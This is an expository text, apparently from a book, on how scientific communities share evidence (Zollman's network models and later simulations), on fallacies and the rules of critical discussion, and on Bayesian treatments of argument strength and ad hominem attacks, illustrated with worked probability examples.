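Zollman's historical example was the stomach ulcer. Doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, because the stain he used does not show the bacterium well. Research on the idea nearly stopped for two decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall did the work on *Helicobacter pylori* that won them the 2005 Nobel Prize. In Zollman's account, research stalled because Palmer's study was too widely read.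 For *Rethinking the History of Peptic Ulcer Disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann searched the medical literature of the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. His paper therefore cannot have caused them to give it up, so Zollman's model loses its best-known real case.

### How narrow the effect is

Zollman assumed that the known method works 50% of the time and the better one 50.1%. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tried other values in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was under 2 percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

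This is because the original problem is extremely hard. In 1,000 trials, a method that works 50.1% of the time succeeds more than 500 times in only about 51% of rounds, so a researcher's results are barely more informative than a coin toss. A method that works 52.5% of the time does so in about 94% of rounds, and misleading rounds are then too rare to mislead a whole community.

Larger groups also have less to gain from sparse links, because they collect more data. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1%, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring found it in every run but took 1,977 rounds on average. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparser communication helps only if the community is small, collects little data at a time and is comparing methods that are nearly equal.

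They also point out that it is strange to ration data in the communities that have the least of it. They would prefer that researchers keep exploring both methods or demand more evidence before dropping one. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five ways to keep a community from settling too early, including larger communities and stronger prior beliefs. Cutting links was only one way to gain accuracy, and the gains often took a lot of resources. A funder that can afford larger trials has little reason to limit what scientists share with each other.

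### Copying what looks successful

In Zollman's model, researchers judge evidence correctly. Real researchers also borrow theories from colleagues who seem to be doing well. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of communities of 20 to 200 scientists. Each scientist did experiments, formed a theory by fitting a small statistical model to the results, and sometimes copied parts of other scientists' theories. Because Louis and Dubova had built the simulated world, they could compare how well a theory seemed to fit with how well it really did.

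Theories looked better than they were in every condition, and the gap grew as the world became more complex. The more strongly scientists preferred to copy apparently successful theories, the better the community's worst theories became (a correlation of 0.36) and the worse its best ones became (−0.57), while the average hardly changed. Copying got rid of bad ideas, but it also left everyone working on similar ones. Even in the communities that were best at telling good theories from bad, the top theories had a median error of 88%, compared with 68% in communities with no preference for success. Copying is therefore a reasonable policy when the main aim is to avoid blunders, but a poor one when a field needs a breakthrough.

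Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* that exchanging information freely can make a group less accurate even when its members update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. They reject the common view that two willing people can never exchange too many messages, and say that social media designers should consider limits on how information flows.

*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about which messages to restrict. It simulates 24 scientists comparing two historical theories of fire. The phlogiston theory held that burning things release a substance and so lose weight, and the oxygen theory held that they take up oxygen and so gain weight. The scientists first saw burnt material lose weight and then saw it gain weight, but after the change only 4 of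 them saw the evidence clearly. They could tell one another what they would expect to observe under each theory, or which theory they favoured. The 20 with faint evidence became nearly certain of the oxygen theory when the others told them which theory they favoured. Without those messages, they were still not nearly certain when the simulation ended 520 rounds later.

In the marble example, people heard only verdicts, which misled them. In Hallgren and colleagues' study, the verdicts helped because the four well-placed scientists were right, and a mistaken verdict would presumably have spread in the same way. The study also supplied both theories in advance and did not let the scientists choose their experiments, so it did not test whether continuing to consider an unpopular theory helps a community.

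### Exchanging criticisms as well as results

None of these simulated scientists argue. AnneMarie Borg, Daniel Frey and colleagues added argument in *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (2018). In their model, a theory is a branching set of hypotheses, some of which are attacked by hypotheses in a rival theory. A scientist who finds an attack on a hypothesis looks for a reply to the attack. A hypothesis counts as defended if its theory contains a reply to every attack on it, and scientists move to a rival theory when it has sufficiently more defended hypotheses than their own.

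In simulations by Borg and colleagues, groups of 10 to 100 scientists shared findings with other teams with a probability of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Groups that never shared did worst. Among the others, those that shared more were about as successful and often finished sooner. They suggest that Zollman's result partly reflects his choice to leave argument out of his model.

They also simulated scientists who reported everything except attacks on their own theory. Withholding these attacks made the community less successful when each team worked on a single theory. It made little difference when teams contained supporters of rival theories, presumably because teammates shared everything, including the attacks. If that holds outside the simulation, a group can partly protect itself from one-sided reporting by putting rivals on the same team. The hospital committee, for example, could include a doctor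 who prefers the old drug.

In this model, a run counted as successful if no theory had more scientists working on it than the best one, which is easier to achieve than the agreement Zollman required. The model also simplifies criticism by making every attack genuine, while real critics are sometimes wrong.

### From models to real groups

A simulation can show that an outcome follows from certain assumptions. Zollman's simulation refutes the claim that sharing more evidence always makes rational researchers more accurate. Whether sharing harms a particular field depends on whether that field resembles the model, and Rosenstock and colleagues note that nobody has a good way to tell. They treat such models as reasons to investigate, and trust a result more when it survives changes to the assumptions. One result that survives is that communities facing a hard problem do better if their members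 pursue different approaches for a while.

Laboratory evidence on communication is mixed. Zollman's 2025 review cites several experiments in which people searched for good solutions to a problem, and groups sometimes did better when members saw less of one another's work. But in one of these, *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had people hunt for oil on a simulated map, and the better connected groups did better, even though this sort of task should favour sparsely connected ones. Zollman acknowledges that many predictions about large groups remain untested.

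The value of independent evidence does not depend on any of these simulations. One endorsement from the careful hospital committee raised the probability that a drug was better from 20% to 67%. A second committee, equally reliable and working independently, would raise it to 94%. If the second committee merely repeated the first one's judgement, the probability would stay at 67%. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that scientists often mistake this kind of repetition for independent confirmation. As people in a field come to share data, methods and collaborators, they trust one another more and confirm one another's findings more often, but each confirmation is weaker evidence. Duede and Evans worry that open science can make this worse, because everyone may adopt the first dataset or program that works well.

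But outsiders often need shared data to find errors, as the SCORE results showed. A field can get both benefits if some people recheck the published data while others collect their own.

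## Rules of argument and what makes a move a fallacy

In the simulations by Borg and colleagues, every criticism was genuine. Members of a real group have to judge whether objections and replies are any good, and they need standards for this that do not depend on whose side an argument helps. Mathematicians have the strictest such standard.

### Steps that preserve truth

A step of reasoning is locally valid if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who founded the online forum LessWrong, uses two steps in algebra to explain the idea in *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* (2018).

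Inferring 2x = 2y from x = y is safe because equal numbers have equal doubles. Inferring y = z from xy = xz is not safe, even though the conclusion is true in some cases, such as when x is 2 and y and z are both 3. If x is 0, y is 4 and z is 17, both products are 0, so the premise is true but the conclusion, 4 = 17, is false.

You can check such a step without considering the proof's conclusion. If the premises are true and every step is locally valid, the conclusion is true, which is how mathematicians come to accept counterintuitive results. A flawed proof can also have a true conclusion. Wiles's reviewers were right to reject his first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, even though the theorem is true.

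Yudkowsky wants people to treat everyday arguments the same way and reject a bad argument even when they like its conclusion. Suppose you accept that humans are warming the climate, and somebody offers one scorching day last summer as evidence. You could let it pass because the day was part of a worldwide run of record temperatures, or you could object because you would dismiss anyone who cited one very cold day as evidence against warming. Yudkowsky considers the person who objects more trustworthy.

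A made-up calculation shows what letting it pass can cost. Suppose a summer has a scorching day with probability 0.9 if the climate is warming and 0.8 if it is stable. A summer with such a day then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 in favour of warming, and a summer without one has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5. In a stable climate, about eight summers in ten will have a scorching day. Someone who starts at 50% and counts all ten summers ends up giving warming a probability of 39%. Someone who counts only the eight hot ones ends up at 72%. In a warming climate, with nine hot summers, that second person would reach 74%, so the belief hardly depends on the climate at all. (The real evidence for warming is a long record from many places, and is far stronger than this.)

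There are also good arguments for false conclusions, but they are much rarer. Yudkowsky's example is the physicist Lord Kelvin, who argued carefully and from several directions that the Earth could not be even 100 million years old. He was wrong because nobody at the time knew about nuclear reactions.

### Why validity is not enough

Some valid arguments are useless. *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2009) gives the example "That is my bicycle; therefore I am the owner." If the premise is true, the conclusion must be true, so the argument is valid, but it will not settle a quarrel over who owns the bicycle.

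In other cases, whether an argument is a fallacy depends on how people know its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example from the philosopher John Biro: every member of a committee went to Eton, Fortesque is a member, so Fortesque went to Eton. If a bylaw admits only Etonians, you can learn from this argument that Fortesque went to Eton. But if the only way to establish the first premise was to ask each member, somebody had to ask Fortesque before stating it, and the argument begs the question.

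But many good arguments are not valid. The pharmacist reasons that the dose is probably too high because three patients with weak kidneys have bled in a month. Her premise could be true and her conclusion false. A hospital that accepted only valid arguments would have to ignore almost all medical evidence.

Adding a premise can make any argument valid, but it only moves the argument's weakness into that premise. Van Eemeren and colleagues discuss the claim that Beethoven could have dictated a symphony to a woman named Rosemary Brown after his death, because the author Elisabeth Kübler-Ross had said that people can communicate with the dead. Adding the premise that everything Kübler-Ross says about the occult is true makes the argument valid, but that premise is doubtful.

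### The textbook list and Hamblin's attack

Since Aristotle, logicians have dealt with bad arguments by naming them. His *Sophistical Refutations* describes 13 ways in which a debater can seem to refute an opponent without doing so. In 1690 John Locke described several kinds of argument that people use to win assent or silence opposition, and gave them Latin names beginning with "ad". He did not call them fallacies, but later writers did, and added more. Irving Copi's influential textbook *Introduction to Logic* (1961) explains 18 informal fallacies, meaning those that formal logic alone does not expose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* lists 231 names. Some of the best known are:

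- Equivocation, the use of one word in two senses. Death is the end of life, the argument goes, and so is happiness, so the two must be the same. But "end" means finish in one case and purpose in the other.
- Post hoc, an inference from order in time to cause. Unemployment fell after the government dropped the petrol tax, so dropping the tax reduced unemployment.
- Straw man, an attack on a distorted version of someone's view. A person who blames industry for global warming hears in reply that industry does not cause all the world's ills.
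- Many questions, a question that concedes something unproven however one answers it. "Are you still hiding the trial data?"

The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin attacked this tradition in his book *Fallacies* (1970), where he called the usual textbook chapter "debased, worn-out and dogmatic". He said that textbooks defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not, and then listed fallacies that did not fit, such as begging the question, which is valid, and the loaded question, which is not an argument. Textbook writers had also taken Aristotle's examples out of the debates they came from. A loaded question traps a debater who may answer only yes or no, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the question when it is printed by itself. Hamblin also noticed how hard it is to show that someone has committed a fallacy. A speaker can drop a damaging hint about where a claim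 came from and, when challenged, say that it was only a remark and not an argument.

The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the definition was less widespread than Hamblin suggested. His complaint about how fallacies were taught has held up better. In 2023, the philosopher David Hitchcock checked six of the most widely used textbooks and found little improvement in their treatment of fallacies.

### Fallacies as broken rules

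Hamblin proposed studying fallacies as bad moves in a dialogue. From 1984, the Dutch theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed this idea into a full theory called pragma-dialectics. It centres on the critical discussion, an idealised exchange meant to settle a difference of opinion on its merits.

A critical discussion has four stages. In the confrontation stage the parties find out what they disagree about, for example when the pharmacist says the dose in the committee's table is too high and the chair says it is not. In the opening stage they establish common ground, such as the results of the main trial, and who has to defend what. They argue in the argumentation stage, and in the concluding stage they decide whether anyone has made their case.

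Ten rules govern these stages. In plain words, and following the version in van Eemeren and Garssen (2023), *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited*, they are:

1. Freedom: do not stop the other party from stating a view or doubting one.
2. Burden of proof: if you state a view, defend it when asked.
3. Standpoint: attack only a view that the other party has actually put forward.
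4. Relevance: defend your view only with arguments that bear on it.
5. Unexpressed premises: do not invent assumptions for the other party, or disown your own.
6. Starting points: do not pretend that something is agreed when it is not, or deny something that is.
7. Validity: if you spell your reasoning out in full, it must be logically valid.
8. Argument schemes: if you do not spell it out in full, use a suitable pattern of argument, such as an appeal to an expert, and use it correctly.
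9. Conclusion: give up a view you have failed to defend, and give up your doubts about a view that the other party has defended conclusively.
10. Language: do not speak unclearly or ambiguously, and do not deliberately misread the other party.

A fallacy, on this theory, is any move that breaks one of the rules.

The freedom rule comes first because people cannot resolve a disagreement that one of them is not allowed to express. A company breaks the rule when it mentions to a newspaper planning a critical article that it is the paper's biggest advertiser. The chair would break it by saying that the dosing table is not open to discussion. In *The Rabbit In The Hat*, Hansen (2002) suggests naming the rule after Mill, who defended the same principle in *On Liberty*.

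People evade the burden of proof by giving a guarantee instead of a reason, as in "You can take it from me that every war leads to another war." They shift it by demanding that the doubter prove them wrong. If the pharmacist asks why the dose is so high, only the chair has a position to defend. If she asserts that it is too high, she must also defend that claim.

The relevance rule excludes arguments, even good ones, for a claim other than the one in dispute. If the question is whether the dose is safe for patients with weak kidneys, evidence that the drug prevents strokes does not answer it. The rule also excludes a defence that appeals only to the speaker's merits or the audience's feelings, as when the chair cites 30 years on the wards.

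The concluding rule resembles Longino's norm of uptake but is stricter about how a discussion ends, because someone whose defence has failed must drop the view. It also limits what the winner may claim. If the pharmacist cannot show that the table is wrong, she must withdraw her accusation, but treating her failure as proof that the table is right would be an argument from ignorance.

Sorting fallacies by the rule they break helps distinguish mistakes that textbooks group under one name, such as the fallacious appeal to authority. Someone who simply vouches for a claim breaks the burden-of-proof rule, someone who offers their own personal qualities as an argument breaks the relevance rule, and someone who cites an expert from the wrong field misuses an argument scheme.

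Van Eemeren and Grootendorst justify these ten rules by saying that each removes an obstacle to settling a disagreement on its merits. Hansen derives eight of them from the freedom and concluding rules. The right to state a view brings a duty to defend it, and the right to doubt a view brings a duty to address the view the other party really holds. Someone who has to give way to a better argument is entitled to insist that it is clear, complete and sound in form, and that it starts from premises they accept. Hansen does not defend the freedom and concluding rules themselves.

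### Do ordinary people recognise the rules?

Rules of argument would settle few disputes if nobody accepted them, so between 1996 and 2008 van Eemeren and colleagues tested whether people without special training judge arguments by similar norms. They wrote short dialogues between two speakers, set in a home, in politics or in science, and asked participants to rate the last contribution from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), with 4 as the neutral point. The last speaker broke a rule in some dialogues and in others said something that looked similar but broke none. The researchers avoided emotive topics and repeated some of the tests in the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia.

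They covered 24 kinds of fallacy. The table gives average ratings for eight of them.

| Move | Fallacious version | Sound counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening the other party directly | 1.86 | 5.41 |
| Threatening the other party indirectly | 3.72 | 5.41 |
| Declaring a view taboo | 2.79 | 5.14 |
| Declaring one's own view beyond question | 2.68 | 5.67 |
| Shifting the burden of proof | 2.37 | 4.51 |
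| Arguing from popularity | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Appealing to pity | 3.86 | 5.06 |
| Arguing from ignorance | 2.56 | 5.56 |

All of the 24 fallacies scored below 4 except one type of ad hominem argument, and every sound counterpart scored above 4. Some fallacies were condemned only weakly, such as the appeal to pity, which scored close to neutral.

The philosopher Frank Zenker raises several doubts about the tests in *Why Study The Overlap Between “Ought” And “Is” Anyways?* (2010). Most participants were young students, a typical sample was about 50, and the dialogues were deliberately simple. The tests covered only four of the ten rules: freedom, burden of proof, argument schemes and conclusion. Participants were also more lenient towards a fallacy when they agreed with the view it supported, a habit Yudkowsky warns against. Van Eemeren and colleagues accept that agreement cannot show that the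 rules are right. A threat would still prevent two people from settling a question on its merits, even if most people approved of threats.

### Fallacies in disguise

Fallacies often work, even though people in the experiments consistently reject them. Van Eemeren and Garssen explain that the experiments used undisguised examples, while real arguers want to win as well as to look reasonable. Outside the laboratory, a fallacy usually looks like a sound move of the same kind.

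A threat can pass as advice. "I would think hard before publishing that, because advertisers can be touchy" is helpful advice from a friend with no influence over the advertisers, but it is a threat from an advertiser who talks as if the consequences were beyond their control. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the speaker controls the harm. In an experiment, participants found threats less unreasonable when they could also read them as advice.

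Listeners also tend to assume that anyone who offers reasons has thought the matter through, especially when the argument is long. The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately remarked that a fallacy which would not deceive a child when stated briefly "may deceive half the world if diluted in a quarto volume". A speaker who knows more than the audience can also present only the favourable facts.

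As a practical defence, the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton attached a set of critical questions to each common pattern of argument. If someone appeals to an expert, the questions include whether the person is really an expert on this subject and whether they were speaking in a professional capacity. If both answers are yes, the audience may presume the claim is true until something overturns it. If either is no, the appeal doesn't support the claim.

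### Fallacies as weak evidence

In *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (2006), the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford matched three textbook fallacies (the argument from ignorance, the circular argument and the slippery slope) with widely accepted arguments of the same structure. They concluded that the bad examples fail because of their content, not their form.

*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) uses Bayes' theorem to measure differences in the strength of arguments. It treats the premise as evidence, the conclusion as a hypothesis, and probabilities as degrees of belief. The likelihood ratio measures how far an argument should change a listener's belief in the conclusion.

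Consider two arguments from ignorance. One is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." The other is "This drug is not toxic, because tests found no toxic effects." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drug is equally likely to be toxic or safe before testing. A thorough test finds harm in 90% of toxic drugs and wrongly reports it in 5% of safe ones. If the test finds nothing, then

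P(safe | nothing found) = (0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.90

Now suppose that the test was a hurried trial on a few patients, which finds harm in only 10% of toxic drugs and has the same rate of false alarms. Then

P(safe | nothing found) = (0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

The two arguments have the same wording, but one raises the probability from 50% to 90% and the other raises it only to 51%. The argument about ghosts is worse still. Nobody would have disproved ghosts whether or not they existed, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, and most people think ghosts very improbable to begin with.

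If the thorough test had shown harm, the probability that the drug was toxic would have risen to 95%, so a positive result would have been slightly stronger evidence than the negative one. Hahn and Oaksford report that positive results are also stronger evidence than negative ones in a wide range of clinical and psychological tests.

Listeners who start with different beliefs will still differ after hearing the same argument. A doctor who gave the drug a 20% chance of being safe should move to about 70% after the thorough test finds nothing, and one who began at 80% should move to about 97%. But both can agree that the result multiplied the odds of safety by 9.5. Hahn and Oaksford accept that the same argument may therefore be a fallacy for one person and not for another.

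Their theory also explains what is wrong with the bicycle argument. Its premise is as doubtful as its conclusion, so it gives nobody a reason to change their mind. Some circular arguments are more useful. Physicists say that electrons exist because 3-centimetre tracks, which are characteristic of electrons, appear in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. This has the same structure as the argument that God exists because the Bible, which is God's word, says so. Hahn and Oaksford argue that the electron argument is stronger because there are fewer other plausible explanations for the tracks than for the Bible.

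A slippery slope argument warns that one step will lead to disaster through a series of others, so its strength depends on how likely each step is to follow from the one before. If there are four steps and each has a 90% chance of following, the chance of disaster is about 66%. If each has a 30% chance, it is below 1%.

In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), Hahn and Oaksford test experimentally whether people's judgements of these three kinds of argument respond to the factors that matter in the theory. They conclude that Bayesian accounts of reasoning can be extended to argument in general.

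Walton and the philosopher Robert Ennis object that people seldom have exact probabilities for their premises. Hahn and Oaksford reply that a rough scale is often enough, such as 0.1 for "very unlikely" and 0.75 for "likely", and that one can check whether changing the numbers changes the answer. In the drug example, a thorough test remains much better evidence than a hurried one under any reasonable choice of numbers.

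### Where the two theories disagree

Hahn and Oaksford object that theories like pragma-dialectics deal with how people conduct a discussion and not with how well the reasons support the claim. They consider agreement second best to being right. If the chair and the pharmacist both trust a trial report that contains a misprint, they could obey all ten rules and still settle on the wrong dose.

The two theories treat the argument from ignorance differently. Under the concluding rule, the pharmacist's failure to show that the dosing table is wrong does not entitle the chair to call it right. On the Bayesian theory, whether it does depends on how hard she looked. Her failure is good evidence for the table if she checked the records of 500 patients and found nothing wrong, but hardly any evidence if she spent only ten minutes looking. The Bayesian answer is the better guide to the truth here.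 A pragma-dialectician could accommodate it by letting the chair offer the search of the records as a new argument, which the chair would then have to defend against questions about how thorough the search was.

Pragma-dialecticians can object that a theory of argument strength misses much of what goes wrong in discussions. Someone who declares a subject taboo, or refuses to defend a claim, has given no argument for Bayes' theorem to assess. Van Eemeren and Garssen count these moves as fallacies because they prevent the parties from resolving their difference. Hahn and Oaksford concede much of this. They say that rules of engagement would be needed even if everyone had a perfect measure of strength, since the strongest argument may go unheard if somebody silences the person who would have made it.

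A group that wants to be accurate therefore has reason to use both theories, the rules to bring out evidence and the probabilities to decide how much to believe based on it. Under either theory, naming a fallacy is not enough to refute an argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the burden of proof is on whoever alleges a fallacy, so a member who calls the pharmacist's reasoning post hoc should be able to say what else might have caused the bleeding. Even if the member is right, that shows only that the pharmacist's argument doesn't support her claim that the dose is too high, and the claim may still be true.

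## Ad hominem arguments

When the pharmacist says that the dosing table is wrong, the chair could reply that she has wanted his job for years. An ad hominem argument (Latin for "to the person") attacks the person who makes a claim in order to defeat the claim. Textbooks distinguish three forms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with these examples:

- Abusive: an arguer holds an unfavourable fact about somebody against their view. Police arrested Thompson last year for hunting without a licence, so we can reject her plan for the wetlands.
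- Circumstantial: an arguer puts somebody's view down to self-interest. Factory owners produced the studies that show their pollution to be within the law, so we can ignore the studies.
- Tu quoque ("you too"): an arguer rejects advice because the adviser does not follow it. A neighbour who recommends regular exercise never takes any, so we need not either.

Thompson may still have a good plan, the studies may be sound, and exercise is healthy whatever the neighbour does.

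Charges of inconsistency often fail because the critic's conduct doesn't actually conflict with the criticism. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, discusses a hunter who, accused of killing animals for amusement, asks why his critic eats harmless cattle. The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan replied that the comparison would work only if the critic were someone who "turns butcher for amusement".

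A personal charge can have some basis and still be irrelevant to the argument. In 2005 the New York chef Rocco DiSpirito supported a boycott of Canadian seafood in protest at the seal hunt. People in the sealing industry called him a hypocrite because his restaurant served foie gras, which comes from force-fed geese. The Humane Society, which was campaigning for the boycott, agreed that foie gras was wrong but still accepted his support. The treatment of the geese may be a reason for DiSpirito to change his menu, but it has no bearing on whether the seal hunt is cruel.

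### Bulverism

The British writer C. S. Lewis thought that people had come to explain why their opponents were wrong without first showing that they were wrong. He named this habit Bulverism in an essay published in 1941 and later expanded. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) retells his story of its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. As a boy, Bulver hears his father insist that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anybody. His method is to "assume that your opponent is wrong, and then explain his error".

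Bulverism is close to the circumstantial ad hominem, which argues that a claim is false because of the speaker's motive. Someone who uses Bulverism assumes the claim is false and uses the motive to explain why the speaker believes it. The explanation can sound convincing even when the claim is true, because true beliefs have psychological causes too. Bulver's father may well have enjoyed correcting his wife, but he was right that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third.

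Lewis compares this with a man who has done his accounts and believes that he has plenty of money in the bank. Nobody can find out whether this is wishful thinking by studying the man's wishes. They have to do the sum themselves (Futility Closet, 2023). If the sum is wrong, it makes sense to ask why. The hospital committee should likewise compare its dosing table with the trial report before discussing anybody's motives. If the table is wrong, learning that the chair copied it from a manufacturer's leaflet would help to prevent another mistake.

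The pharmacist's ambition might even be why she checked the table. Popper relied on competitors to look for faults that an author doesn't want to find, and a group that dismisses every critic with a motive would lose most of its critics.

Lewis wanted people to settle first, on purely logical grounds, which arguments fail. Listeners can do this with a calculation, but many claims come without an argument they can work through.

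### When a claim rests on somebody's word

Suppose the pharmacist tells the committee that three patients have bled. Until somebody checks the records, the members have only her word, so it matters whether she is careful and honest. Once they have read the records, it matters much less. If she also argues that the table lists twice the dose in the trial report, her character doesn't matter, because anyone can compare the two documents.

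In the notation of probability, for a listener who can fully assess the argument,

P(claim | argument, author) = P(claim | argument)

Statisticians say that the argument "screens off" the author, meaning that once a listener knows the argument, knowing who made it adds no further evidence about the conclusion. The author still matters until then, because good authorities tend to have good arguments.

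The rule against judging an argument by its author has two limits. A listener who cannot judge the argument can reasonably rely on the author's expertise as a guide. An author can also leave out unfavourable evidence, which a reader who checks only what is on the page will not discover. In mathematics, reviewers can check every step of a proof by a known liar. In an experimental science, they can check the statistics, but they usually have to trust that the experiment took place as described.

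Walton's critical questions turn this into a test. He accepts that attacks on character are often reasonable, as when a lawyer cross-examines a witness. For an attack on character he asks:

- How good is the evidence for the accusation?
- Is character relevant in this kind of discussion?
- Does the attacker conclude only that the person deserves less credibility, or that everyone should reject the argument whatever other evidence supports it?

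When the charge is inconsistency, he also asks whether the person's words and conduct really conflict, and whether the person can explain the conflict. In his example, a parent who smokes tells a child not to, and the child replies that the parent smokes too. The parent may answer that nicotine is addictive and that repeated failure to quit is a good reason never to start. The child can reasonably question the parent's sincerity, but he commits a fallacy if he concludes that smoking must be harmless.

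Here is how the questions sort the cases so far.

| Attack | Does the claim rest on the person's word? | What the attack can show |
|---|---|---|
| A witness has lied in court before | Yes | The testimony deserves less weight |
| Thompson hunted without a licence | No, others can read the plan | Nothing about whether the plan is good |
| The factory owners paid for the pollution study | Partly, if they took the measurements | Someone independent should repeat the measurements |
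| The parent smokes | No, there is medical evidence | At most, that the parent is insincere |
| The chef serves foie gras | No | The chef is inconsistent |

### How much a discredited source should change a belief

Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, calculate how far an attack on the speaker should move a listener. Let C be the claim, a the speaker's statement in its favour, and R the proposition that the speaker is reliable. The listener does not know whether R is true, so the probability of hearing the statement combines both possibilities:

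P(a | C) = P(a | C, R) × P(R) + P(a | C, not-R) × P(not-R)

The same formula, with not-C in place of C, gives the probability of hearing the statement if the claim is false. Oaksford and Hahn assume that an unreliable speaker is equally likely to assert or deny the claim, whether or not it is true. In the simplest version, a reliable speaker is always right.

Suppose a man urges you to invest in his company. You have no opinion about the company, so your prior probability that it is a good investment is 0.5. You take him to be reliable, with a probability of 0.99. Then

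P(a | C) = 1 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.995

P(a | not-C) = 0 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005

P(C | a) = (0.995 × 0.5) ÷ (0.995 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 0.5) = 0.995

Now somebody tells you that he is a sociopath, and you lower the probability that he is reliable to 0.5. This gives

P(a | C) = 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

P(a | not-C) = 0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

P(C | a) = (0.75 × 0.5) ÷ (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.75

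Your confidence has fallen by about 0.245. Compare a doctor who advises you to stop smoking and turns out to smoke. You already knew a good deal about smoking, so your prior was 0.8. While you trusted the doctor, your belief was 0.999. When the doctor's reliability drops to 0.5, it becomes

P(C | a) = (0.75 × 0.8) ÷ (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.92

The same damage to the speaker's reliability lowers the listener's confidence in the claim by less than 0.08, because most of that confidence came from elsewhere. A personal attack should therefore matter most on questions the listener knows least about.

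If r is the probability that the speaker is reliable, the likelihood ratio of the statement is (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r), which is 199 at r = 0.99, 3 at r = 0.5 and 1 at r = 0. So even a completely successful attack on the speaker, which lowers r to 0, only returns you to the probability you gave the claim before the speaker said anything. Such an attack can cancel the speaker's support for a claim, but it is not evidence that the claim is false.

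A speaker's perceived reliability also limits how far an argument can raise a listener's belief. *Argument Content and Argument Source*, by Hahn, Harris and Corner, developed the model behind these calculations. If a listener starts with a belief of 0.5 and gives the speaker a 0.6 chance of being reliable, that belief can never rise above 0.8, however strong the argument would be from a trustworthy speaker. This limit applies only while the listener has to take the argument on trust.

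Someone with a financial interest tends to err in one direction, unlike a coin toss. Suppose there is an even chance that a manufacturer's consultant reports honestly, that honest reports are right 90% of the time, and that a dishonest consultant always praises the drug. If the drug works, the chance of praise is 0.95 (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5). If it doesn't, the chance is 0.55 (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5). Praise then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 and raises a belief from 50% to only 63%, compared with 90% for praise from a colleague known to be honest. But the consultant's criticism counts as much as the honest colleague's, because a dishonest consultant would never make it. A listener who discounts everything an interested party says will therefore lose some of the best evidence available.

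Discrediting a speaker is not evidence that their claim is false unless the speaker knows the truth and usually says the opposite, and few real speakers are that consistent.

### What people think of personal attacks, and what the attacks do

In the Dutch ratings of reasonableness, which ran from 1 to 7, van Eemeren and Garssen report an average of 2.91 for the abusive form, 3.89 for the circumstantial form and 4.45 for tu quoque ("you do it too"). Legitimate personal attacks scored 5.29. People therefore distinguish fair from unfair attacks, but they still rate tu quoque on the reasonable side of the scale. They judged all three forms more strictly in scientific discussions than in domestic or political ones. In two later experiments, people found abusive attacks much less unreasonable when the target seemed to be posing as an authority. An attacker can exploit this by answering an ordinary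 argument as if the speaker had claimed special expertise.

These ratings don't measure whether an attack changes anybody's mind. Oaksford and Hahn adapted some of the same dialogues and asked 32 psychology students how convinced one of the speakers should be. In one dialogue, a conversation with a man leads somebody to think that Fords may drive better, and a friend objects that the man "doesn't know the first thing about cars". Averaged over all the dialogues, the attacks lowered belief in the disputed claims from 0.50 to 0.37. The three ad hominem forms together moved the students about as much as a control did, although only the ad hominem forms broke the rule that nobody may prevent another person from stating a view.

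The control was itself a personal attack, on a scientist whom colleagues had twice caught tampering with results. The experiment therefore shows that people did not discount an attack for breaking a rule of discussion, but not that insults work as well as evidence. It used only one dialogue topic for each form, and the abusive attack was, if anything, slightly weaker than the others. The source-reliability model accounted for 96% of the variation in the average ratings, but Oaksford and Hahn adjusted four numbers by hand to fit eight averages, so the close fit is weaker evidence for the model than the percentage suggests.

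Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, ran a version of the Dutch experiment that measured changes in belief. They conclude that people are extremely sensitive to whether a fact is relevant, and that theories based on rules of discussion cannot explain the results. They also doubt that jurors can ignore a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to.

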